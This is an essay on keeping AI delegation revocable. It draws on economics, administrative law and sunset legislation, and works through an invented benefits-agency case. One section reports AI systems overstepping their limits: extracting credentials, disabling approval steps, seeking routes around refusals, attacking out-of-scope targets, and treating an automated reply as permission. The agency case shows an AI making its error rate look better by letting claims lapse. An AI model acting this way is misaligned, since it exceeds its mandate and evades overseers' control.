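# How to Design Grants of Authority to AI That Can Be Taken Back

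## What it takes for a grant of authority to be revocable

In a revocable grant of authority, one party (the principal) lets another (the delegate) act on its behalf and keeps the right to take that authority back. Legislatures make such grants to regulatory agencies, boards of directors to chief executives, and governments and firms to suppliers. The grant includes the act that confers the authority and the authority's limits, duration and conditions. Revocation is the withdrawal of the authority before its term ends.

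Organisations now make grants of this kind to AI systems, some of which make decisions and carry them out without a person approving each one. The Pentagon's withdrawal of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, shows that whether a principal can revoke such a grant is already a practical question. Law, public administration and corporate governance have a much longer record of delegating power conditionally, but nearly all of it concerns people, who have careers, salaries and reputations to lose. That record applies to AI only by analogy, and the analogy is closer in some respects than in others.

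### The right to revoke, the ability to stop, and the cost of stopping

When people call a grant revocable, they may mean that the principal has a legal right to withdraw it, that someone can technically make the system stop, or that the principal could cope with the consequences. A hospital may be free to cancel its contract for a records system, and its engineers may know how to shut the system down, but it will do neither if its wards cannot treat patients without the records.

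The legal right to act and the technical ability to do so are more easily separated with software than with people. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that the protocols through which AI agents identify themselves can show that an agent had technical authorisation, but not under what legal authority it acted or whether anyone validly granted that authority. If a firm ends an agent's mandate by letter on Monday but the agent's access credentials keep working until Friday, the agent can still do everything it could before for four days, without the authority to do it. *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft by Bucci and Lu for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, says that whatever part of the system checks whether a request is authorised has to register the withdrawal and block further actions. A system that checks only when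 a session opens will miss a revocation made an hour later.

For AI agents that act on a person's online accounts, *Delegation Rights* (2026) specifies that a working revocation would invalidate the active credentials, stop pending execution, and leave the person's underlying account intact. The last condition matters because a user who can dismiss the agent only by closing the account has to give up far too much to exercise the right.

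Products often fall short of this. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of failures between people and agents, examines whether users could limit what an agent would do, stop it partway, and reverse what it had done. In the incidents behind this part of the taxonomy, people could not halt the agents through the interface they used to direct them, and the control that finally worked was physical or administrative. Where a limiting control existed, it usually covered the whole capability. Figma, a design software company, disabled its Make Design feature for everyone, for example. These incidents were collected because something went wrong, so they cannot show how common the problem is, but they do show that vendors give users the means to hand over authority without equally good means to take it back.

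A lawyer can draft the right to revoke and an engineer can build the means to stop, both on the day of the grant. The capacity to bear the consequences of revoking depends on the principal keeping up the staff, skills and alternatives needed to do without the delegate for as long as the grant runs. The principal can lose this capacity without anyone deciding to give it up.

### Formal and real authority

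Even a principal with all three may not know when to use them. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what is decided. Shareholders formally control a board, and the board formally controls the top executives, but the executives often rubber-stamp what the divisions propose. This happens because a superior can always reverse a subordinate's decision but will hold back if the subordinate knows much more and their aims are not too far apart.

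Suppose, in an example loosely based on their model, that the owner of a chain of cafés asks her manager to find a site for a new branch. Most of the available sites would lose money, but one would bring her a profit of 100,000. In 60% of cases, that is also the site the manager would most like to run. In the other 40%, his favourite would bring her nothing. The manager has studied the market and recommends his favourite. The owner has not studied it. If she approves, she can expect 60,000 on average. If she refuses, she gets nothing, and if she picks another site without studying the market, she may well make a loss. She therefore approves his recommendation each time. She can overrule him whenever she likes, but she doesn't know enough to identify the 40% of cases in which she should.

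In Aghion and Tirole's model, the owner and the manager each become informed with some probability. Suppose the owner learns enough to judge for herself in 10% of cases and the manager does in 80%. The owner has full formal authority in every case, but she actually decides in only 10% of them. In 72% (90% of 80%), she is uninformed and he is informed, so his choice goes through. In the remaining 18%, neither knows enough and nothing happens.

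The same model gives a reason to expect the owner to look less closely as the manager gets better. She gets the full profit B if she investigates successfully and αeB on average if she doesn't, where e is the probability that the manager is informed and α is the average share of the profit that his favourite site brings her. A successful investigation is therefore worth (1 − αe)B to her, before subtracting the cost of her time. That comes to 52,000 when α is 0.6 and e is 0.8, but only about 6,000 when the manager is almost always informed (e = 0.99) and almost always wants what she wants (α = 0.95). It is sensible for her to pay less attention to a good manager, but doing so leaves her less able to notice if he changes.

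Aghion and Tirole also show that a superior with many subordinates checks each of them less, that urgent decisions get a cursory investigation, and that several owners who split the profits may each leave the checking to the others. A system that decides thousands of cases a week at high speed almost inevitably creates the first two conditions.

Their argument rests on a model rather than measurements, and they acknowledge that real authority is hard to measure. Counting how often a superior overrules a subordinate misses the proposals he never makes because he expects a refusal. A year without reversals could mean that the superior is firmly in charge, that the subordinate is excellent, or that the superior has stopped looking. The model also leaves an uninformed superior some power. If the subordinate can supply evidence that she is able to verify, she can withhold approval until he proves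 that the project would not be disastrous. She can use her formal authority this way without understanding the project, as long as she can check the evidence.

Park (2026), an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, applies the distinction to AI in *Behavioural feasible set*, arguing that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs between them can acquire real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off. Human approval alone does not prevent this. Reviewers also need adequate information, competence, time and a practical ability to refuse, according to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026). *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) warns that a checkpoint without these can become a formality, because people tend to defer to automated output. It also reports that explanations and confidence scores have not reliably improved the joint performance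 of people and machines, so a longer memo may not help the café owner much.

### Two sources of trouble

The owner's difficulty comes from the two standard problems of delegation. Information asymmetry means that the delegate knows things about the work that the principal does not. Diverging preferences means that the delegate, if left to decide alone, would choose differently from the principal. The damage comes from the combination, because either problem is tolerable without the other. An owner who knows the sites as well as her manager does will catch him when he favours his own convenience, and if he wants exactly what she wants, she loses nothing by knowing less than he does.

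Both problems are familiar from government. Agencies know more about their fields than the legislatures that created them and the courts that review them, and they may drift from their public purpose through capture by outside interests or internal pressures. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, finds the same two problems in AI and therefore takes administrative law as a model for it.

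Information asymmetry applies to AI with little adjustment. Diverging preferences need more care, since an AI system need not have the personal or career interests that a human agent has. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) treats such systems as lacking intention and attributes the divergence to biased training data, errors in the model's specification and poorly defined objectives. Park adds the vendor as another source. An organisation that buys a commercial model delegates judgement to a system whose limits another company has set, which he calls "stacked delegation". The buyer can change its instructions to the system but not the system's training. Park tested whether this matters by comparing versions of Meta's Llama, a model with openly available weights, before and after the training that instils the vendor's values. The version with this training was much less able to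 change its recommendation when the business context gave legitimate reasons to. The scenarios were artificial, and some of that rigidity is meant to prevent harm, but the buyer did not choose it and cannot negotiate its removal.

Principals restrain people with pay, promotion and the threat of dismissal, none of which has an obvious counterpart for a model. A human delegate who is unsure how far a mandate goes can also ask, or decline to act, whereas Bucci and Lu observe that automated systems act as far as their rules permit. However, Aghion and Tirole's main argument for giving up formal authority is that a subordinate who fears being overruled will put in less effort. There is no obvious reason this should apply to software, and if it does not, a principal loses less by keeping the power to overrule an AI system than by keeping it over a person. Caputo also sees some hope that researchers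 will come to understand an AI system's reasons for acting better than anyone can understand a human official's.

### Genies and sovereigns

This matters more the more open-ended the grant is. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* distinguishes a genie, an AI that carries out a command and then waits for the next, from a sovereign, an AI that acts on its own in pursuit of broad and possibly long-range objectives. (The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 15* notes that an AI doing an ordinary office job unsupervised would also count as a sovereign.) Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes the genie's kind of task as one the system can finish with limited time and effort. A principal who regrets such a grant can withhold the next command, so each command is also a decision to renew the grant. A sovereign doesn't stop to wait for commands, so nothing prompts the principal to reconsider, and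 the principal has to actively revoke the grant to end it. By then the system's actions have built on one another, and revoking the grant interrupts something half done. Bostrom thinks the line between genie and sovereign is fine, and a principal can cross it without noticing, for instance by replacing a thousand separate requests with one standing instruction.

### Two tests

A mechanism for keeping a grant revocable may work well with an ordinary delegate in the first month and fail later. Two tests reveal how it is most likely to fail.

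One test of a revocation device is whether it still works when the delegate is more capable than the people who oversee it. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) argues that existing delegation works because the principal can monitor the delegate, assess its performance and revoke the grant. Legislators may find a central bank's reasoning opaque, for example, but they can see whether inflation is on target, question the governor, and eventually appoint another one. These checks fail separately, so if one is weak, the others still work. Rost argues that a large enough gap in capability makes them fail together, since each depends on the overseers' ability to judge performance for themselves. He concludes that the power to shut down a system this capable needs a technical guarantee as well as a legal one, and that using the power must not require abilities the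 overseers lack.

Rost reasons about a hypothetical system far beyond any human institution, and he concedes that several such systems checking one another might change parts of the analysis. But his definition of the dangerous gap is also useful for much less capable systems. He calls the gap "radical" once overseers can no longer evaluate the delegate independently, and a narrow system could reach that point in its own field simply because nobody has time to redo its work.

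The other test is dependence, or whether the device still works when withdrawing the delegate would harm the principal more than it is willing to bear. Aghion and Tirole call a form of this "contingent delegation", in which the delegate acts without prior approval and the principal can step in afterwards at some loss to itself. Their examples are impeaching a president and ousting a company's management through a takeover. If stepping in means a loss of c, the principal will tolerate every smaller loss the delegate causes and act only on larger ones. Extending their reasoning a little, once c exceeds the largest loss the delegate might plausibly cause, the principal never acts, and the arrangement is in practice the same as one with no right of revocation, even if the wording of the grant has not changed. This is easy to miss in standard theory, which, as *Artificial Intelligence in Government*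 notes, assumes that the principal holds the stronger bargaining position, while governments that buy AI often work within constraints set by vendors and infrastructure.

### An invented case: the benefits agency

A hypothetical agency receives 10,000 benefit claims a week. Before the grant, its 250 examiners decided 40 claims each a week. The agency then authorised an AI system to decide claims, and let examiners go as the system took on more of the work. Three years into the grant, the 50 remaining examiners decide 2,000 claims a week and the AI system decides the other 8,000.

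The agency's legal right to revoke hasn't changed, and its engineers can switch the system off in an afternoon. But 8,000 claims a week would then go undecided, creating a backlog of 32,000 after four weeks. To keep up, each remaining examiner would have to decide 200 claims a week, five times the normal load.

The loss of staff also makes it harder to tell whether the delegate is capable. The 200 examiners who left were the agency's fallback, and they could also tell a good decision from a bad one. If all 50 remaining examiners dropped their own work to re-examine the system's decisions from scratch, they would get through a quarter of them, and another 2,000 claimants would wait.

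Suppose the head of the agency learns that the system gets one claim in fifty wrong. That makes 160 wrong decisions a week, some of them refusals to people with no other income. But if she switches the system off, 8,000 people a week will get no decision, so she will probably leave it running and ask the vendor for a correction. She might well do the same if it got one claim in ten wrong, or 800 a week. In the first month of the grant, when most of the 250 examiners were still in their jobs, she could have switched the system off over 160 wrong decisions a week.

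## Writing the limits of the mandate

The head of the benefits agency had the most control on the day she made the grant, when she could still decide what the AI system was allowed to do. The scope of a grant is the set of actions and purposes it permits. If she left the scope vague, she would later find it hard to show that the system had exceeded it.

There are four common ways to write a scope. A closed list names the only things the delegate may do, for example read claim files, write to claimants, and grant or refuse claims. A stated purpose, such as deciding claims promptly and correctly, sets the goal and lets the delegate choose how to reach it. A list of prohibitions permits everything except what it names, such as contacting a claimant's employer. A resource limit caps how much the delegate can do or spend, for example at 8,000 decisions a week.

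The differences show when something happens that the drafter didn't foresee. Under a closed list, the delegate has to stop, and work piles up. Under a list of prohibitions, it may go ahead, so the drafter has to think of every harmful action in advance, and a delegate more capable than she is will find some she missed. Under a stated purpose, the delegate is the first to judge whether an action is allowed. A resource limit can't separate good decisions from bad ones, but a clerk can check it by counting, even if nobody understands how the delegate works. Most mandates combine several of these limits.

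### Acts outside the list

English law once enforced closed lists strictly. An act beyond a body's powers is ultra vires, and a court can set it aside for that reason alone. The founding document of the Ashbury Railway Carriage and Iron Company allowed it to make and sell rolling stock and to trade as "mechanical engineers and general contractors". Its directors agreed to finance a railway that a contractor named Riche was to build in Belgium. The company backed out, and Riche sued. In Ashbury Railway v Riche (1875), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that "general contractors" covered only contracts connected with the company's kind of engineering. The agreement was therefore void from the start, and even a unanimous shareholder vote could not have made it valid.

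The doctrine's most expensive application came a century later. In the 1980s Hammersmith and Fulham, a London council, entered into hundreds of interest rate swaps, contracts in which two parties exchange interest payments calculated on a notional sum. The notional sums totalled about £6 billion, many times the council's debt. No statute mentioned swaps, but one let councils do anything "conducive or incidental to" their functions, and the banks argued that this covered managing debt. In Hazell v Hammersmith and Fulham (reported in 1992), the House of Lords disagreed. Its ruling made every council's swaps void, including those that councils had used to reduce their risk. Banks lost hundreds of millions of pounds, and courts spent years working out who owed what to whom.

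The judges in Hazell had to decide only whether councils had the power to make the swaps, not whether the swaps were wise. Someone who knows much less than the delegate can apply a test like that. But the ruling came years after the trading began, and outsiders bore much of the loss.

Company law largely abandoned the doctrine, partly because lawyers got around it by writing objects clauses that listed every business they could imagine. By the 1960s courts were upholding clauses that allowed any business the directors thought advantageous to the company. The limit then gave shareholders little protection, yet it could still void a contract with a supplier who had never read the company's documents. Under the Companies Act 2006, a British company's objects are unrestricted unless its articles restrict them. Exceeding a restriction no longer makes a contract void for lack of capacity, but the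 directors are still liable to the company for the breach.

That compromise works poorly for AI, because a model has no salary or position to lose. Declaring an act void also doesn't unsend a letter or restore a deleted file. But an access system can refuse any request that is not on the list before the AI acts, whereas nothing stopped Ashbury's directors from signing. A closed list therefore works well for AI, provided that software enforces it in advance.

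### How a short list grows

A list of powers can also expand through interpretation, without anyone amending it. The US Constitution's list of Congress's powers does not mention a bank, and in McCulloch v Maryland (1819) the Supreme Court had to decide whether Congress could charter one. The last item on the list lets Congress make laws "necessary and proper" for carrying out its other powers. Maryland argued that "necessary" meant indispensable, but Chief Justice John Marshall held that it covered any appropriate means to a legitimate end, so Congress could charter the bank. To support this reading, he pointed out that the drafters had written "absolutely necessary" elsewhere, and that the Tenth Amendment, unlike the earlier Articles of Confederation, does not confine the federal government to powers "expressly" delegated.

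The power to regulate commerce "among the several States" grew further. In 1824 the Court held that it included navigation. After decades of narrower rulings on manufacturing, the Court accepted in 1937 that it reached labour relations in a factory whose output crossed state lines. In Wickard v Filburn (1942), the Court extended it to wheat that never left the farm. Roscoe Filburn, an Ohio farmer, had a federal allotment of 11.1 acres of wheat and sowed 23. He owed a penalty of $117 on the excess, although he meant to use it on his own farm. The Court reasoned that a farmer who grows his own wheat doesn't buy any, and that many such farmers together would affect the national price. The Court didn't strike down another law for exceeding the commerce power until 1995.

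Each of these steps relied on a causal link between the listed power and something near it. Words such as "necessary", "relevant" and "affecting" give more authority to a delegate that knows more about causes, because it can point to more real links. An AI system also interprets its mandate far more often than a court does. The expansion from McCulloch to Wickard took 123 years, and courts published opinions at every stage, whereas the benefits system applies its mandate 8,000 times a week.

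### Who interprets the mandate

American courts have changed how far they let an agency interpret its own powers. The Clean Air Act regulates each "stationary source" of pollution, and the Environmental Protection Agency decided to count a whole plant as one source, so that a firm could add equipment if it cut emissions elsewhere on the site. The Supreme Court upheld that definition in Chevron v Natural Resources Defense Council (1984). It told courts to accept any reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute by the agency that administered it.

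The Court overruled Chevron in Loper Bright Enterprises v Raimondo (2024), a case about whether herring fishers had to pay for the federal observers on their boats. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may consider the agency's view. Caputo reads the decision as a finding that deference gave agencies too much autonomy with too little oversight. The Court formally relied on the narrower ground that the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires courts to decide questions of law. It also left standing the earlier decisions that relied on Chevron, so overruling Chevron did not itself undo the agency actions those decisions had upheld.

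An AI agent usually has even more latitude than Chevron gave to agencies. It acts on its own interpretation of its instructions, and often nobody checks whether that interpretation was reasonable. A principal could adopt something like Loper Bright by appointing a person, independent of the vendor, to settle what disputed terms mean. This person would not need to match the system's skill at deciding claims, just as judges can interpret a fishing law without knowing much about fish. People harmed by an agency's rule can sue, but a benefits claimant may never learn that the system has a mandate. The interpreter therefore could not rely on claimants to raise disputes and would have to search the system's records for doubtful readings.

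Two other doctrines concern how much power a legislature can delegate in general terms. Since 1928 the Supreme Court has required Congress to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Court applies this test leniently and has struck down statutes under it only in 1935. In FCC v Consumers' Research (2025), challengers to the contributions that telephone companies make towards service for poor and rural customers argued that a power to raise money needs a numerical ceiling. The Court, still lenient, held that it was enough to limit the contributions to what was "sufficient" for purposes that Congress had described.

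The major questions doctrine is stricter. In West Virginia v EPA (2022), the Court held that an agency claiming a power of great economic or political significance must point to clear authorisation from Congress. In Learning Resources v Trump (2026), it ruled that an emergency statute allowing the president to "regulate" imports did not allow him to impose tariffs. Only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine, and the other three thought ordinary interpretation was enough, so the doctrine's reach remained unsettled. Together, the two doctrines let Congress delegate in vague terms but make it hard for an agency to use those terms to justify claiming very large powers.

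Caputo proposes applying these limits when AI is used to govern AI. Each delegation would have a specific purpose and an intelligible principle. Some matters, such as critical risk thresholds or the military use of autonomous AI, might stay with people, or with AI systems under close human instruction. In one of his examples, a company must decide when its models need a comprehensive safety evaluation. An AI system could do the research and propose a threshold under clear guidance, and an accountable person would accept or reject it. In another, an AI could allocate a limited budget for red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). It would have to explain its choices, a requirement modelled on the courts' "hard look review", and a person would have to approve any very large shift.

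Caputo calls the analysis preliminary. He accepts that administrative law fits some problems of AI governance badly and that the Supreme Court is reworking the field's foundations, and he leaves precise decision rules to later work. The analogy also has a gap. These doctrines restrain agencies because independent courts apply them and agencies generally obey. Caputo provides for human approval but does not describe a body that would do the courts' job. Without one, the delegate would decide for itself what an intelligible principle requires.

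The major questions doctrine may be the most useful of these rules for a drafter, because it works against the kind of growth seen in Wickard. The head of a benefits agency can define "major" with a number, which the Supreme Court has never done. A mandate could provide, for example, that no general phrase authorises a change in practice affecting more than 100 claimants a week.

### Scope in AI systems

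OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 edition), which describes how the company's models should behave, says the user and the model should agree on the scope of a long task. The scope covers which sub-goals the model may pursue, what side effects are acceptable (including money spent and data disclosed), and when the model must pause for approval. The model should keep to the spirit of the scope, ask when something unforeseen comes up, and never widen the scope on its own.

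OpenAI also leaves the broadest possible purpose, benefiting humanity, out of its models' mandate. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that this is the company's goal and that OpenAI does not want models to pursue it autonomously. They should instead follow a chain of command made up of the Model Spec and applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. If a model could draw authority directly from the good of humanity, its mandate would be like the US Constitution's "necessary and proper" clause without the list of powers that limits that clause.

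Agents increasingly hand parts of a task to other agents, and the scope of their authority can grow at each handover. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes narrowing it instead, with each agent passing on only the permissions a sub-task requires. If the first agent can read and change every claim file, the sub-agent that checks addresses might get read-only access to the address field. The paper also proposes separate controls on which permissions an agent may pass on, because an agent can be good at a task and still be a poor judge of other agents. It accepts standing permissions for routine work that is easy to reverse. In areas such as healthcare, it recommends issuing a permission only when a task needs it and withdrawing it when the task ends, partly because an outsider can trick an agent into misusing valid credentials.

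Their framework is a proposal, and numerical caps need a further rule. Suppose an agent with a cap of 8,000 decisions a week creates ten sub-agents and gives each the same cap. No sub-agent has more authority than its parent, but together they can make 80,000 decisions a week. As with Filburn's wheat, the total matters more than any one share. An agent should therefore divide its cap among its sub-agents rather than give each the full amount.

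### Whether models stay within scope

Models don't reliably read a mandate as a closed list. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes misaligned behaviour in coding work mainly to over-eagerness and to models assuming that actions are allowed unless someone has explicitly and unambiguously prohibited them. That assumption is the reverse of the rule in Ashbury.

OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks in simulation, using a monitor to flag behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. The monitor flagged 34 cases for Astra and 73 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it extracted a service's secret credential and used it to read messages. In another, a user asked for an hourly helper to deal with failing code checks. Astra gave the helper every available action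 across its connected systems and turned off approval for individual actions, which is the opposite of what Tomašev and colleagues recommend. Such cases were rare, but at Astra's rate, a system handling 8,000 benefit claims a week would produce about five a week, though benefit claims have little in common with coding tasks.

Astra also did better than Sol in OpenAI's tests of explicit barriers. After a warning such as a refusal of access, Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.

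The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found the opposite ranking in a harder setting. It put models into simulated cybersecurity exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to be on by accident. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), a pre-release version of Astra completed an attack on software outside the scope of the exercise in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its own, and GPT-5.5 never did. AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity, and the models could not reach any real system. The models may also have behaved differently because they suspected a simulation, although AISI considers it possible that Astra would attempt the same thing outside one.

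A separate count in OpenAI's system card shows that more explicit wording prevented most out-of-scope attacks, but not all. When the stated scope did not mention internet access, Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra attacked such targets in 2 of 500 runs (0.4%). The remaining failures are hard to attribute to inattention, since Astra's written reasoning considered scope in every run in a subset that AISI examined.

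Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply saying to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. An instruction in the mandate to ask for permission is therefore a weak safeguard if nobody is there to answer.

AISI had already seen a possible effect of an incomplete scope outside a simulation. In July 2026 it ran seven models through 122 runs of a cyber exercise, and AISI reports that agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks that the agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope. The agents also had live internet access so that they could download tools, but neither list covered the internet, and nobody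 had told them what else they could or could not use it for. AISI regards this gap as a possible contributing cause.

Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably keep to its authorised scope in internal tests. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards on high-risk cyber requests. Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra was easier than withdrawing it after release would have been, because no customer yet depended on it.

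### A mandate for the benefits agency

The head of the benefits agency might combine the four ways of drafting like this:

1. The system decides claims promptly and correctly under the agency's published rules.
2. It may read the claimant's file, ask the claimant for any information necessary to decide the claim, grant or refuse the claim, and notify the claimant.
3. It may not contact anyone else about a claim, reopen a decided claim, or change any system's permissions.
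4. It may decide at most 8,000 claims a week.
5. It refers any claim that it cannot decide within these terms to an examiner.

Suppose the published rules also treat a claim as withdrawn if the claimant doesn't answer a request for information within 14 days. The system gets 160 of the 8,000 weekly claims wrong, or 2%, and 100 of those errors are among the 1,000 difficult claims. After the vendor adjusts it to reduce errors, the system starts asking the 1,000 claimants with difficult claims for a year of bank statements. Each request is defensible, because a statement might reveal income the claimant left out. But 300 people don't reply, and their claims are treated as withdrawn.

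The system now decides 7,700 claims a week. If the 300 that lapsed were typical of the difficult ones, about 30 errors disappear with them, and the error rate falls to 1.7%. But each week 300 people receive neither money nor a refusal they could appeal. The system has stayed within all five clauses by reading "necessary" as Marshall did, and it need not have intended to avoid anything. The head of the agency has little reason to investigate, since the lapses also keep the backlog down.

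She could replace "any information necessary" with a closed list of documents, or limit requests to 400 a week. She could also count a lapsed claim as a refusal, which would restore the right of appeal. A rule requiring specific authority for any new practice that affects more than 100 claimants a week would have covered this practice, even if she hadn't foreseen requests for bank statements.

### What narrow drafting costs

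If the list allows only payslips, tenancy agreements and proof of identity, the system has to refer a claim from a self-employed person who has no payslip. If this happens with one claim in ten, examiners receive 800 more claims a week. Each examiner handles 40, so the extra claims would occupy 20 of the 50 examiners who remain. The agency could instead ask examiners only to approve or reject an exception, which might take a tenth of the time and occupy two of them. However, an examiner who sees hundreds of requests a week, nearly all of them harmless, will probably stop reading them closely.

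Asking for approval prevents some harm. In simulated workplace tasks, OpenAI tested its models with and without a policy that told them when to stop and get the user's consent. The policy reduced the rate of misaligned outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra. A principal who sees so little benefit may drop the confirmations, much as the café owner checks a good manager less. But AISI's results show that the same model can behave much worse in a different setting.

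The agency can limit the drawbacks of narrow drafting by using it only where mistakes are hard to undo. Tomašev and colleagues similarly call for stricter control of irreversible tasks. The mandate could state a broad purpose for sorting files and drafting letters that an examiner will send. For refusing a claim or letting it lapse, which can leave someone without rent money for months, it would set out a closed list of permitted actions and assign a person to answer the system's questions.

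Even then, requests for exceptions will show where the list is too tight. If examiners approve the same exception every week, it becomes part of the mandate without anyone deciding that it should. The agency head should treat a recurring exception as a proposal to amend the mandate, and either adopt it in writing, with whatever consent a wider scope requires, or tell the examiners to stop approving the exception.

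## Setting an expiry date and what happens when it comes

The benefits agency's mandate specifies what the system may do, but not when its authority ends. If the head of the agency becomes uneasy about the system, she has to revoke the grant and make a case against something her colleagues are used to. Under a sunset clause, the authority ends on a set date unless she renews it, so the people who want to keep the system have to make the case for it.

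Expiry dates are an old idea. The US Constitution limits army funding to two years at a time, and Alexander Hamilton defended the limit because it would force Congress to debate regularly and publicly whether to keep an army. Thomas Jefferson thought every law should lapse after 19 years, so that no generation could bind the next. James Madison objected that the lobbying before each expiry would cause instability.

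### What the default changes

Gersen (2007) points out in *Temporary Legislation* that the only formal difference between a temporary law and a permanent one is what happens if nobody acts. This matters a great deal in a legislature because passing anything is hard. A bill has to get through committees, both chambers and usually the president, and its opponents only need to stop it once. The obstacles that protect a permanent law from repeal also make it hard to renew a temporary one.

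An expiry date also shifts some of the political effort behind a law to later legislatures. A temporary law is usually easier to pass, and its opponents have little reason to work on repealing it if it will soon expire. But to keep the law, a later legislature has to pass it again, which is harder than blocking a repeal. Gersen concludes that the total effort could be greater or less than for a permanent law. He is more confident that Congress gains power over the agencies and that today's majority gains some control over what later ones discuss. In 1992, expiring laws significantly constrained the agendas of about 56% of congressional committee chairs. In exchange, today's majority accepts a greater risk that a later one will rewrite the law.

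This part of the analogy is weak for AI. The head of an agency can renew a grant with a signature, and if renewal takes no effort, she may sign every year as readily as she would have left a permanent grant in place. The drafter has to make renewal take effort, as Congress's procedures do automatically, for instance by requiring a published review before she can sign.

Gersen's argument about information carries over to AI better. The renewal decision comes when people know more, which helps most if the first decision was likely to be wrong. Panic about a new risk has time to fade, and so, presumably, does enthusiasm for a new technology. Lobbyists who know more than legislators also have a reason to be honest if they must come back for renewal. Gersen compares this to venture capital, where investors release money in stages and can abandon the company at any stage. With AI, the incentive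 to be honest works on a vendor that wants next year's contract, but it is much less clear that it works on the model.

However, better information helps only if someone uses it. Congress extended a tax credit for hiring certain workers, and later made it permanent, despite extensive evidence that it had little or no effect on hiring. A temporary trial can also mislead. People rush to use a temporary benefit, which makes it look more effective than a permanent version would be. They also put off costly changes that may soon be pointless, which makes a good policy look weak. Gersen notes that a legislature may therefore choose the wrong policies to extend. A vendor might similarly put its best engineers on the benefits system for the trial year and then move them elsewhere.

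### Who pays for renewal

Rebecca Kysar, a tax scholar, took a less favourable view in *The Sun Also Rises* (2006). A business that benefits from an expiring tax break needs legislators to renew it every few years, and they can ask for favours each time. This gives them a reason to keep extending the tax break temporarily rather than end it or make it permanent. Viswanathan (2007), in *Sunset Provisions in the Tax Code*, also argued that uncertainty about renewal lets legislators extract money and favours from lobbyists. He added that Congress used tax sunsets to get around budget limits while enacting what were really permanent laws. As Viswanathan notes, Kysar relied on case studies, so her article can show how such bargaining works but not how common it is.

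Kysar (2011), in *Lasting Legislation*, argued that temporary laws lack the benefits claimed for them and harm the political process. She recommended a presumption against them in most cases.

Her argument about favours implies that whoever needs the renewal more will make concessions to get it. In the first year of the benefits grant, the vendor needs it more, so the agency can ask for a lower price or better records. By the third year, with 50 examiners left, the agency needs it more, and the vendor can raise its price.

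### What happened in the American states

Colorado passed the first modern state sunset law in 1976. Under such laws, an agency usually closed on a set date unless the legislature reviewed and renewed it. By 1982, 36 states had some form of sunset review, according to research cited in *Sunsets Are for Suckers* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022). But a survey that Richard Kearney published in 1990 found that 12 states had discontinued their reviews. The reasons included cost, intense lobbying, and far fewer agency closures than reformers had expected.

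Baugus and Bose (2015), in *Sunset Legislation in the States*, counted the results of 505 reviews carried out in 11 states between 2005 and 2014. The legislatures ended 104 of the boards and laws under review, or 21%. But 79 of those were in Ohio, which reviews many small boards and ad hoc committees. The other ten states ended 25 of 231, or 11%, and four of them ended none. The count covers different years in different states, and it can't show how many boards would have closed without a sunset law.

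Terminations are rare for good reasons. A board's members, staff and licence holders notice a threat to close it, while most taxpayers have never heard of the board. A legislature can also fix a board instead of closing it. After a 2002 review, for example, Maryland abolished its board of electrologists, who remove hair with electric current, and gave the work to a committee under the nursing board.

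Baugus and Bose expected to find that legislators used sunset reviews mainly to collect favours, as Kysar's argument suggests, but they found only weak signs of this. In the 25 states with available information, they checked whether review committees were more partisan than the legislature and whether party leaders were involved. Both were true in only one state. They did not examine donations, so they could not rule favours out.

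They argue instead that the threat of expiry gives legislators bargaining power. Most state legislators work part-time, and they can credibly threaten to let one small board expire, but not to cut a whole department's budget to discipline that board. Texas once let its dental board lapse after the board failed to reach a compromise the legislature wanted. If this explanation is right, a sunset law can work even when few agencies close, as long as some do.

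Texas has the best-known sunset programme. Its legislature created the process in 1977, partly because the public often saw agencies as inefficient and intrusive, according to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025). Ten legislators and two members of the public sit on the commission, which makes recommendations to the full legislature. The commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* lists 603 reviews since 1977. As a result of these reviews, 42 agencies and programmes were abolished outright, and another 54 were abolished and their work moved elsewhere. The commission also claims $1.1 billion in savings and extra revenue, and a return of $17 for every dollar it has received since 1985.

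Those are the commission's figures for its own work. Baugus and Bose report a higher estimate from the Nevada legislature's sunset subcommittee, which put Texas's savings at $783.7 million over 27 years against costs of $28.6 million, or $27 saved per dollar spent. The subcommittee also runs sunset reviews, and it used official cost estimates for proposed laws, which can differ from what a state ends up spending. In his 2009 doctoral thesis, Jonathan Waller found no statistically significant difference in spending between states with and without sunset laws. These findings are compatible because the commission's $1.1 billion comes to about $23 million a year, which would hardly show in a state budget of more than $100 billion.

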